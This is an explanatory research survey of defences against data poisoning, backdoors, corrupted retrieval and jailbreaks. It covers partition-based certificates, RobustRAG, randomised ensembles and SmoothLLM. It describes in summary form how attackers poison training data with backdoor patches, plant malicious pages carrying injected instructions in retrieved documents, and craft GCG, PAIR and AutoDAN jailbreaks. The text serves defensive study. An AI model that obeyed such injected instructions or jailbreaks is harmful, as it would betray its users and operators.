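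Models need fewer labelled examples if they can learn general visual features without labels. Levine and Feizi therefore let every model learn features from all the pictures, and then use only the labels in its own part. This works only if the attacker can change labels but not pictures. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test pictures could withstand 392 changed labels.

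### Random and overlapping portions

Bagging, an older ensemble method, trains each model on a random sample of the data. One example can end up in several samples, but most samples miss any given example. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much protection this gives. If the attacker alters r of n training examples and each model draws m examples, a sample misses all the altered ones with probability (1 − r/n)^m. Every other model might switch to the runner-up, so the label is safe if

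p_A − p_B > 2 · [ 1 − (1 − r/n)^m ],

where p_A and p_B are the two classes' shares of the vote over all possible samples.

Suppose the leading digit has 90% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, and each model trains on a random sample of 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images. If the attacker alters 305 images, about 40% of the models will have at least one of them in their sample. Even if all those models switch their votes from the leading digit to the runner-up, the leading digit stays just ahead.

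Training a model on every possible sample is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and estimated each label's share of the votes with confidence bounds, much as randomised smoothing does. The system abstains if the bounds overlap. On MNIST, it certified the right label for 91.1% of the 10,000 test digits against 100 poisoned examples, with at most a 0.1% chance that any certificate was false.

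Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, argue that DPA works better than methods based on random samples. On CIFAR-10, DPA certified more than 46% of pictures at 10 changes and about 34% at 20, while the random-sample methods stayed below 40% and 25%. They also object that the random-sample methods have a chance of error that accumulates when a service has no limit on its number of inputs, whereas DPA has no such chance of error. But Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change, while it counts as two under DPA, so bagging's result for 100 altered MNIST digits should be compared with DPA's result for 200 changes. That result is 86.5% with 1,200 parts, below bagging's 91.1%, though the networks also differed.

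Wang and colleagues propose finite aggregation, which lets portions overlap in a fixed pattern. It splits the data into k × d small parts, copies each part into d larger portions, and trains one model on each of the k × d portions. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example affects 1/k of the models.

Finite aggregation improves on DPA by counting the effect of each poisoned example more carefully. DPA's guarantee assumes that every poisoned example affects a model that voted for the leading class. In finite aggregation, each example affects d models, and some of them probably voted for the runner-up already, so the attacker gains nothing from them. In the earlier vote of 60% to 30%, with k = 100 and d = 10, if every group of ten models casts six votes for the leading class, three for the runner-up and one for another class, a poisoned example reduces the lead by at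 most 1.3 percentage points instead of 2. The vote then tolerates 23 changes instead of 14 or 15. Real groups are less even, and the certificate has to assume that the attacker picks the most damaging ones.

The measured gains on CIFAR-10 are accordingly small, and they take many more models.

| Method | Models | No poisoning | Certified at 10 changes | Certified at 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
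| DPA, k = 50 | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite aggregation, k = 50 | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| DPA, k = 250 | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Finite aggregation, k = 250 | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% |

All these figures are calculated as if the attacker could use the full number of poisoned examples allowed against each test picture separately. A real attacker poisons the data once and may not be able to change every vulnerable prediction with the same examples. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute how many predictions can change at the same time. They also propose replacing bagging's random samples with ones chosen by a hash, which limits how many models any single example can affect.

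Better voting schemes may not add much more protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If the conjecture holds, DPA and finite aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible result, provided that the developer uses the most data-efficient learner. Further progress would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples. Jia and colleagues did this by starting from a classifier already trained on ImageNet, which they assumed nobody had poisoned, and raised their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

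### Separation compared with noise

Noise can protect training data too. The developer trains many models, each on a different noisy copy of the whole dataset, and takes a vote among their predictions. As in randomised smoothing, the guarantee relies on overlap between the noisy versions, so it covers only changes that are small compared with the noise. Levine and Feizi describe a method of this kind by Weber and colleagues whose largest certificate was an L2 distance of 2 across 13,007 MNIST digits combined. An attacker could reach that limit by turning four pixels of one digit from black to white.

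When models are trained on separate portions of the data, the guarantee comes from the models that never saw the poisoned example, because it cannot affect them however extreme it is. The guarantee holds up to a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain distance, and its formula does not include the number of pixels. Bagging trains models on random samples, but it also relies on the models whose samples missed the poison.

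Jia and colleagues compared bagging with two other defences on a simple task, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. With 50 poisoned examples, bagging certified 96.95% of the test digits, while a method based on differential privacy and another that randomly flips pixels and labels certified none. The flipping method is at a disadvantage here because its certificate is measured in changed values, and replacing one digit can change 784 pixels and a label.

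### Larger datasets and larger attacks

Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the data was split into three parts, which can tolerate at most one change, and to 18.3% with 16 parts, which can tolerate at most eight. Accuracy fell less on easier tasks. When the system only had to include the right class among 100 guesses, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 parts.

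Training k full-size models with DPA takes about as much computation as training one, because each example still goes to only one model. Using the system takes more, because every input goes through all k models. Wang and Feizi reduced this extra computation by making the layers of each network narrower by a factor of √k, which cuts the computation per model to roughly 1/k. Their 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single wide one, but 119 seconds instead of 15 to label 50,000 pictures. Finite aggregation takes more computation than DPA, since it trains d times as many models on portions of the same size.

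These drawbacks make the method unattractive for large language models. A developer would have to train every model on a fraction of the text, accept that each is less capable, and run all of them for every answer.

DPA often resists more poisoning than it can certify, because one bad example seldom changes a model's vote. Wang and Feizi tested this with a backdoor attack. They added a black patch to randomly chosen training pictures, labelled them all as one class, and measured how often adding the same patch to a test picture produced that class.

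| Poisoned pictures | 16 × 16 patch, one model | 16 × 16 patch, 16 parts | One-pixel patch, one model | One-pixel patch, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

With 1,281 poisoned pictures and 16 parts, each model sees about 80 of them, too few to teach it to respond to a single pixel but plenty for a large patch. So splitting the data helps against subtle backdoors but hardly at all against conspicuous ones once the attacker has poisoned 0.1% of the data. The attack was simple, with the poisoned pictures spread evenly across the parts. An attacker who could choose which parts the pictures went to might concentrate on nine of the 16 and win the vote with fewer pictures. Wang and Feizi make that harder by giving each pixel a random weight in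 the hash.

### Separate answers from retrieved documents

Many language-model systems look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These systems ordinarily put all the documents into one prompt, so a single malicious web page can supply a false fact, or tell the model to ignore its instructions, and affect how the model uses the rest of the prompt.

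*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies separation to the retrieved documents. Its system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers. RobustRAG uses the same model for every document, so it needs no retraining.

For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose it retrieves ten documents, and one is a malicious page that has displaced the lowest-ranked honest document. If the answers from the nine remaining honest documents split 6 to 3, the malicious page can only make the vote 6 to 4. In general, for the leading answer to be sure of winning, its lead among the remaining honest documents has to be larger than the number of malicious ones.

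Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG handles this in two ways.

- Keyword aggregation extracts the important words from each answer and counts each word once per answer. It keeps the words that appear often enough and asks the model to answer from those words alone. With the settings for short answers, a word needs two appearances if all ten documents produce an answer, so one malicious page cannot introduce a word of its own. If only five documents produce an answer, one appearance is enough and this protection disappears.
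- Decoding aggregation combines the answers while the model writes. Before each word or word fragment, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns after reading each document. A malicious document can add at most 1 to any total. If the leading option is not far enough ahead, the system can use the one the model would choose without any documents.

Xiang and colleagues certify an answer by working out every response the attacker could cause and checking the worst one. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B with ten documents from Google, one of which is malicious. The rows for written answers use keyword aggregation. The injected instruction is to give the attacker's answer.

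| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Ordinary RAG, injected instruction | RobustRAG, injected instruction | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, news | 79% | 78% | – | – | 69% |
| Short answers, news | 61% | 64% | 1% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, general | 57% | 56% | 2% | 55% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 18.2 | 59.2 | 46.4 |

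The attack barely affected RobustRAG's accuracy on short answers, but the guarantee covers only about half of that accuracy. A stronger attack might close some of the gap, or the proof may underestimate RobustRAG's robustness. Each question set had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times as long, because each run of the model reads only one short document.

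The guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten documents are malicious. RobustRAG also has trouble with questions that no single document can answer. If the founding dates of two universities are on separate pages, neither page alone shows which university is older, and the model may answer "I don't know" for each page. Putting several documents in each group helps only if the right ones end up together, and it leaves fewer votes. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one document could answer. They suggest splitting complex questions into simpler ones, each with its own vote.

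### Keeping the documents that agree

Keyword aggregation discards most of what the documents contain, which may explain the lower score for biographies. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) describe a later system, *ReliabilityRAG*, that uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions and gives the whole set to the language model in one prompt. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 agree and so do 1, 2 and 5, it keeps 1, 2 and 3. Shen and colleagues report that the system resists attacks better than earlier methods and performs well on long answers.

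With a perfect contradiction checker, the system would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are malicious and the checker's error rates are low enough. With eight honest documents out of ten, their formula requires the checker to report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. If its rate is close to that limit, it can miss at most about 14% of the real contradictions between honest and malicious answers. With 80 honest documents out of 100, the limit on false contradictions falls to about 0.6%, although the theorem applies only when the number of documents is large. The checker they used is about 91% accurate on a standard test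 and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure a slightly different skill, but the results give little reason to assume that the checker meets the theorem's conditions.

The proof also assumes that a malicious document leads to an answer that contradicts those from honest documents. Shen and colleagues argue that it must, since the attacker wants a different answer. But the model later reads the chosen documents together, so an attacker could try to write a document that gives the usual answer when read alone and misleads the model only when combined with others. RobustRAG's keyword method is not open to this attack because it never puts the original documents in one prompt.

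The two teams also disagree about using search rankings. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because an attacker may be able to manipulate it, while Shen and colleagues point out that search engine developers have more than 20 years of experience resisting such manipulation. For up to about 20 documents, ReliabilityRAG uses rank only to break ties, so a malicious page near the top gains little. For larger collections, it draws small samples of documents and favours the more reliable ones, which gives an attacker whose page reaches the top more influence.

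## Whether unpredictability itself protects

A majority vote makes a system's answers more predictable, whereas many random defences are meant to work by being unpredictable, so that an attacker cannot prepare for a choice the system has not yet made. Modelling attack and defence as a game shows when this works.

Suppose a developer has two models that both label a picture correctly. Change A fools only model 1, change B fools only model 2, and no change within the budget fools both. The attacker knows both models and may submit one altered picture. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeds.

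| Developer's rule | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Always use model 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Always use model 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a defender has two models, and each attack fools only one of them. An attacker who knows how the defender chooses between the models always succeeds if the choice is fixed, but succeeds only half the time if the defender flips a fair coin. A biased coin protects less well, because the attacker can target the model that is chosen more often.

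### A mixture against an attacker who pays

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) looked for a Nash equilibrium of this game when all possible classifiers and attacks are allowed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In one version of the game, the attacker incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each picture altered, which represents limited computing power or the risk of detection.

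When altering a picture carries a penalty, the attacker alters only pictures close enough to the boundary between two classes to cross it. If the classes are "cat" and "dog", the attacker moves every cat in a narrow strip on the cat side over to the dog side, leaving only a few dogs in the strip. The developer's best response is to relabel the strip "dog", but this creates a new boundary for the attacker to exploit. Pinot and colleagues proved that this cycle never settles while both players are deterministic, so no deterministic classifier is best against every attack.

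They also proved that a random mixture can improve on any deterministic classifier. The mixture uses the original classifier with probability α and otherwise uses the classifier that best responds to the original's attacker. α must exceed both λ, the attacker's penalty for making an attack, and 1 − λ. Suppose λ is 0.3 and α is 0.8. An attack that always succeeded against the original classifier now succeeds 80% of the time. An attack that fools only the other classifier succeeds 20% of the time, which is too rarely to justify the penalty of 0.3. If attacks carry no penalty (λ = 0), the theorem does not apply because no α meets the condition.

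The proof assumes that the attacker does not randomise. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues let both the attacker and the defender randomise and showed that approximate equilibria then always exist.

Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples computed against the first, then used the second for a random 20% of predictions. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was right 55% of the time under PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for the first network alone. Without an attack, the mixture was right 80% of the time, compared with 83% for the first network alone. The attack used both networks and their probabilities to maximise the average loss.

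### A better attack on mixtures

The average loss turned out to be a poor target for attacks on randomised ensembles. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains why with linear classifiers. Suppose an attacker can move an input a distance of at most 1, and the ensemble picks at random between two equally likely classifiers whose boundaries are each 0.8 away, in perpendicular directions. Moving the input a distance of 1 straight towards either boundary fools one classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time. The gradient of the average loss points halfway between the two directions, so a step of length 1 along it moves the input only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither classifier.

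Their attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each classifier, it computes the smallest change that would fool it, adds that to the changes made so far, and keeps the result only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. For deep networks, it treats each network as linear around the current image and repeats the procedure in small steps. The table gives robust accuracy for mixtures that Dbouk and Shanbhag built using Pinot and colleagues' method, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

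| Pictures and network | Adversarially trained network alone | Mixture, attack on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Every mixture was less robust than its adversarially trained network alone. The second network, which had no adversarial training of its own, was easy to fool on nearly every picture, and these mixtures used it for about 10% of predictions. An attacker could therefore cause errors in that 10% even on pictures that the robust network still classified correctly. In the first row, the robust network's accuracy under attack was 45.7%, and 90% of that is 41.1%, close to the mixture's accuracy under ARC. The result does not contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because the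 attacks in these tests carried no penalty.

A mixture of models trained to have different weaknesses fared worse. When Dbouk and Shanbhag picked at random among three networks trained with DVERGE, robust accuracy was 43.4% under the attack on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC. It was this low even though each network was right about 87% of the time on examples computed against the others. If no single change to an input could fool two of the networks at once, the random pick would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

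### When a mixture beats its best member

In a follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two models helps against free attacks. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' error rates under attack. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but cannot fool both with the same change, as in the opening game. A fair coin has an error rate of

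(η₁ + η₂ − s) / 2,

and it beats the better model if and only if s > |η₁ − η₂|. If the condition fails, the developer should always use the better model. A biased coin is never the only best choice.

For example, suppose the two models fail on 54% and 58% of inputs. If s is 10%, choosing between them by coin flip fails on 51%. If s is 3%, it fails on 54.5%, which is worse than using model 1 alone. In practice, s is small because attacks that fool one model often fool the other.

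If M models all have the same error rate η, no mixture of them can have an error rate below η/M. Real mixtures fall far short of that limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small networks, starting each from the weights of the one before and training it on attacks against the whole mixture so far. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.0% for one network to 47.4% for the mixture, while the limit would allow 88% if all five networks failed as often as the first. Five networks trained separately, with no effort to make them differ, already reached 45.8%.

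They also compared their mixtures with deterministic ensembles that average the scores of every member. With four ResNet-18 networks, picking one at random gave 52.1% accuracy under attack, and the ensemble gave 52.2%. The random pick protected no better, but it ran only one network per prediction instead of four.

In problems with two classes, if attacks carry no penalty for the attacker, then for any random classifier some deterministic one does at least as well. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues, 2023) also discusses this further limit on randomisation.

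1. Let q be the chance that the random classifier answers "cat" for a given picture. Pick a threshold t between 0 and 1, and answer "cat" whenever q is above t.
2. Take a picture of a cat, and suppose the attacker can push q down to 0.6 but no lower. The random classifier then fails 40% of the time. The threshold rule fails only if t is 0.6 or more, which covers 40% of the possible thresholds.
3. The same holds for dogs, with the attacker pushing q up. The average failure rate over all thresholds therefore equals the random classifier's failure rate.
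4. At least one threshold must do as well as that average or better.

In the opening game, a threshold below one half means answering "cat" if either model does. No single change defeats this rule on pictures of cats, but either change defeats it on pictures of dogs. Choosing a model by coin flip fails half the time on both. The rule does as well as the coin flip if cats and dogs are equally common, and better if cats are more common. Random choice thus helps a developer who must use one of the two models as it stands, but not one who can combine their answers freely. This argument does not hold if attacks carry a penalty, which is why Pinot and colleagues could reach the opposite conclusion.

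### What repeated attempts do to a random defence

All these results are for one attempt per picture. An attacker who can submit the same picture N times against the fair coin succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)^N, which is 75% after two attempts and 99.9% after ten.

The same applies to a classifier that makes random mistakes only rarely. The table gives the chance that it is right on every attempt.

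| Right on one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use the term Nag Factor for the advantage an attacker gains by retrying an input until a random defence fails. They compare a random defence with its deterministic variant, which draws the random values once and reuses them for every prediction. If the random defence is right on an input with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. The deterministic variant gives the same answer to that input every time, and that answer is right with probability p. Since p^N is never more than p, the deterministic variant should do at least as well against repeated attempts.

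The inequality holds only on average, although Lucas and colleagues write it as if it held for every input. If the random defence is right 99% of the time on each of 10,000 pictures, the deterministic variant gets about 9,900 of them right however often the attacker resubmits them. The random defence gets only about 3,660 right on all of 100 attempts. But the deterministic variant is wrong every time on the other 100 or so pictures, and the random defence would have been right on all 100 attempts for about 37 of those.

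The accuracy lost to repeated attempts also depends on how the mistakes are spread across pictures. If a random defence is always right on 90% of pictures and right half the time on the rest, its accuracy is 95% on one attempt and about 90% over ten. Further attempts barely lower it, because only the borderline pictures ever change label. When Wang and colleagues used DiffPure to purify each attacked picture ten times, they found many whose label changed between runs.

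To measure the effect on smoothing, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They divided the copies into groups of n and counted each group's majority label as one prediction. The share of groups with the correct label gave the chance of being right on one attempt. As the number of attempts grew, random smoothing became less accurate than the deterministic variant at every n they tried, including n = 100.

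A larger vote reduces the problem because adding copies makes chance errors in a close vote rarer. But once those errors almost never occur, the system almost always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker faces almost no uncertainty either.

Guarantees for a single noisy prediction also weaken when an attacker can try repeatedly. Pinot and colleagues' 2021 work on noise defines risk under attack as the expected error of one random draw, so its guaranteed accuracy of 45% against L2 changes of 0.5 covers one attempt. If every picture had exactly a 45% chance of being classified correctly on each attempt, only 20% would be classified correctly on both of two attempts, and 0.03% on all of ten.

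### Attacking the deterministic variants

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker who computes gradients, by running PGD against three random defences and their deterministic variants.

For smoothing, the two versions became equally robust at about five noisy copies per prediction. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining answers at many points around the picture, whether or not those points are random. The second defence adds noise to a picture and then adjusts the picture to raise its score from an energy-based model, which measures how typical an input is. Its two versions were almost equally robust.

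DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, gave a different result. The researchers fixed the noise it adds at the start, then tried versions that cycled through several fixed noises.

| Version of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One fixed noise | 67% |
| Two noises in turn | 83% |
| Three noises in turn | 88% |
| Fresh noise each time | 88% |

Fresh noise may have given real protection here, because an altered picture has to work under a draw that the attacker has not seen. PGD may also have coped badly with changing noise, and the result for two noises supports this second explanation. An attacker could ignore one noise and target only the other. Accuracy would then be 67% under the targeted noise, and under the other it should be no higher than on unaltered pictures, about 91% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The average would be at most about 79%, so the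 attack that left accuracy at 83% did worse than this simple plan. With three noises, the plan would leave accuracy at about 83% at most, while the actual attack left it at 88%.

Later attacks reduced the random version's accuracy to about 50% or less with one purification per picture, which also suggests that 88% was much too high. The size of the true gap is still unclear, because the fixed version would probably lose accuracy under a stronger attack too. Fresh noise probably helps somewhat, since *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* found that these purifiers protect poorly once the attacker knows the random draws. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the measured robustness survived with a single fixed noise, but their attack may have been too weak to support that conclusion.

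A deterministic variant makes such doubts easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a given picture fools it. Lucas and colleagues propose choosing one to six directions in the space of possible changes, testing a grid of points along them, and running PGD in the same small region. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the defence may be obfuscating its gradient. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence known to obfuscate its gradient. The grid found adversarial examples for 95% of the pictures that any method could exploit, while a single run of PGD found them for 63%. On an undefended model, the figures were 98% and 92%.

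### A fixed vote that keeps the guarantee

In theory, fixing the noise can invalidate a smoothing certificate, which relies on the noise being independent of the picture. An attacker who knows the fixed noise can design the picture around it.

A large enough set of fixed draws can restore a guarantee. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, draw t sets of random values in advance and take a majority vote over the t resulting predictions. Consider a picture on which the random classifier fails less than half the time, by a margin of at least η, whatever allowed change the attacker makes. For any one change, the chance that the fixed vote goes wrong shrinks exponentially as t grows. Adding up these small chances over all |A| allowed changes shows that

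t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

draws are enough to make every change fail at once, except with a small probability controlled by δ. An attacker who knows all the draws gains nothing, because the result covers every allowed change. The fixed vote can even do better than the random classifier. If the random classifier fails 40% of the time under the worst change, the vote never fails. There is no such promise for pictures on which it fails half the time or more.

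The formula requires far more draws than anyone would use. With a budget of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, so for η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, t is about 87 million.

Dong and Xu proposed a defence in which three-quarters of the filters in the first layer are random and change at every prediction. Ahmadi and colleagues adapted it by training 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and got good results by having them vote. They compared this vote with one over 30 fresh draws of the original defence.

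| CIFAR-10 test | Vote of 11 fixed networks | Vote over 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| One full-size step | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The differences are small, and part of them may come from having 11 trained networks instead of one. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD but did less damage here, so it probably did not suit either system. Still, these tests show no sign that fresh randomness helped.

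### Attempts, detection and knowledge

Whether unpredictability is worth having depends first on what a failed attempt costs the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, the developer detects a failed attempt with probability d, and the first detection ends the attack. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

s / ( s + (1 − s) · d ).

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | No failures detected | 1 in 100 detected | 1 in 10 detected | All detected |
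|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

The game-theoretic case for randomness applies to the last column. An example is a guarded entrance where a person sees every rejected face and a failed attempt may lead to arrest. Lucas and colleagues describe the column with no detection, which is closer to a spam filter that anyone can test with thousands of messages. Even when the developer detects one failure in ten, an attack that works half the time will nearly always get through.

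Protection also depends on what the attacker knows. With fresh randomness, an attacker who rehearses on a private copy cannot be sure of success, even knowing everything except the next draw. A fixed secret seed gives this protection only until it leaks. How much a secret seed helps is unclear, because in smoothing tests by Lucas and colleagues, knowing the fixed noise gave the attacker no measurable advantage once the system used five copies.

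A developer might try to get both benefits by computing the seed from the picture and a secret key. The same picture then always gets the same answer, so resubmitting it achieves nothing. But changing one pixel by one level produces a new seed and a new draw, so the attacker can keep trying with pictures that look identical. Limiting attempts per user rather than per picture avoids this weakness, as long as the attacker cannot freely open new accounts.

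## Voting over altered prompts in language models

Text has no pixel values, so a developer who wants to vote over noisy copies of a prompt has to change characters or words. The attacks also differ from those on images. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and no perturbation budget applies, so the attacker can make the prompt as long or as strange as they like.

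Three automated attacks recur in the tests below. GCG appends a computed string of seemingly meaningless characters to the request. PAIR uses a second language model to write readable prompts and improve them after each failure. AutoDAN refines jailbreaks that people wrote.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) bases its defence on the fragility of GCG's strings. Randomly changing a small share of a string's characters often cut the attack's success rate to less than a tenth.

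1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually about ten.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random, either by inserting extra characters, by replacing scattered ones or by replacing one continuous stretch. The system changes the whole prompt because it doesn't know which part, if any, is the attack.
3. Give each copy to the language model and collect the answers.
4. Have a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not. The judge may be another language model or a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal.
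5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the others.

The last step makes sense when the judge detects only refusals. Such a judge cannot tell a harmful answer from an ordinary helpful one, and the system has to be able to return helpful answers. If the system could recognise harmful answers, it could simply withhold them.

With no defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Voting over more than six copies of the prompt, each with randomly replaced characters, cut the success rate to less than 1% on both models. Two copies cut it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2, because a tie counts as a refusal and the attack therefore has to work on both copies.

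Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to compute one string, while the defence needs at most about 20 per prompt. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker can compute a string once and use it many times, while the service must run the extra copies on every prompt, including harmless ones.

They also tested an adaptive attack. Random character changes have no useful gradient, so they computed GCG strings against a smooth substitute for the defence, then tried them on the real one. These worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. This is weak evidence of robustness because using a substitute often weakens an attack, as Dhillon and Carlini warned after their work on image classifiers.

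SmoothLLM lowers the quality of answers for ordinary users. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The loss is larger on tasks that depend on exact wording. In a later test by another team that included Robey, Vicuna met 46.8% of the detailed requirements in a set of instructions when undefended, and 18.7% when SmoothLLM replaced scattered characters.

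Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that avoids this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that it protects about as well as the standard version. As they describe the rule, though, the system would also answer an attacker's original prompt if the model refused every altered copy, because the vote would find no jailbreak.

### How many changes an attack survives

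Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for the chance that the defence works. They assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. If α is the chance that a random copy has at least k changes in the string, the vote refuses with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

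where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the ordinary formula for getting at least half heads with a biased coin. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the full proof.

The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If k, the number of changes to the string needed to disable the attack, is eight, the attack fails in roughly 80% of copies, and a vote over ten copies leads to a refusal about 99% of the time. If k is 12, the attack fails in fewer than 10% of copies, and the vote leads to a refusal less than 1% of the time. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on k, which is a property of the attack.

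Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working at a fixed number of changes. They ran GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that success fell off gradually. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of changed characters. After six changes the attack still worked about 4% of the time, and on this curve the rate never falls below 1.3%.

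They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, under which the attack may still succeed on an altered copy with probability up to ε after k or more changes. This multiplies the old value of α by 1 − ε. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string. An organisation accepts ε = 5%, reads k = 6 off the curve, and changes 24 characters in each copy. Each copy then disables the attack at least 93% of the time, and a vote over ten copies easily meets the organisation's target of 95%.

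The formula requires a value of ε for the particular attack string in the prompt, but the curve gives an average over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive any number of changes and the rest survive none. The average success rate is 5%, but a surviving string succeeds in all ten copies, so the vote does not stop it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge other limits, including that they tested only models with seven billion parameters and that their curves may not hold for other attacks. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

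### Rewriting the prompt

Changing characters is less effective against readable jailbreaks, because both people and language models can still read a sentence with typing errors. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. In later tests on GPT-3.5, the reductions were much smaller, from 92% to about 60% in one and from 56% to 34% in another. Robey calls social-engineering jailbreaks a notable concern in Penn Engineering's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*.

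Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, keep the vote but replace the character changes with rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. The language model itself summarises, paraphrases or reformats the prompt, translates it into French, corrects its spelling, changes its tense or substitutes synonyms. A summary of a jailbreak may leave out the fictional story that made the harmful request seem acceptable.

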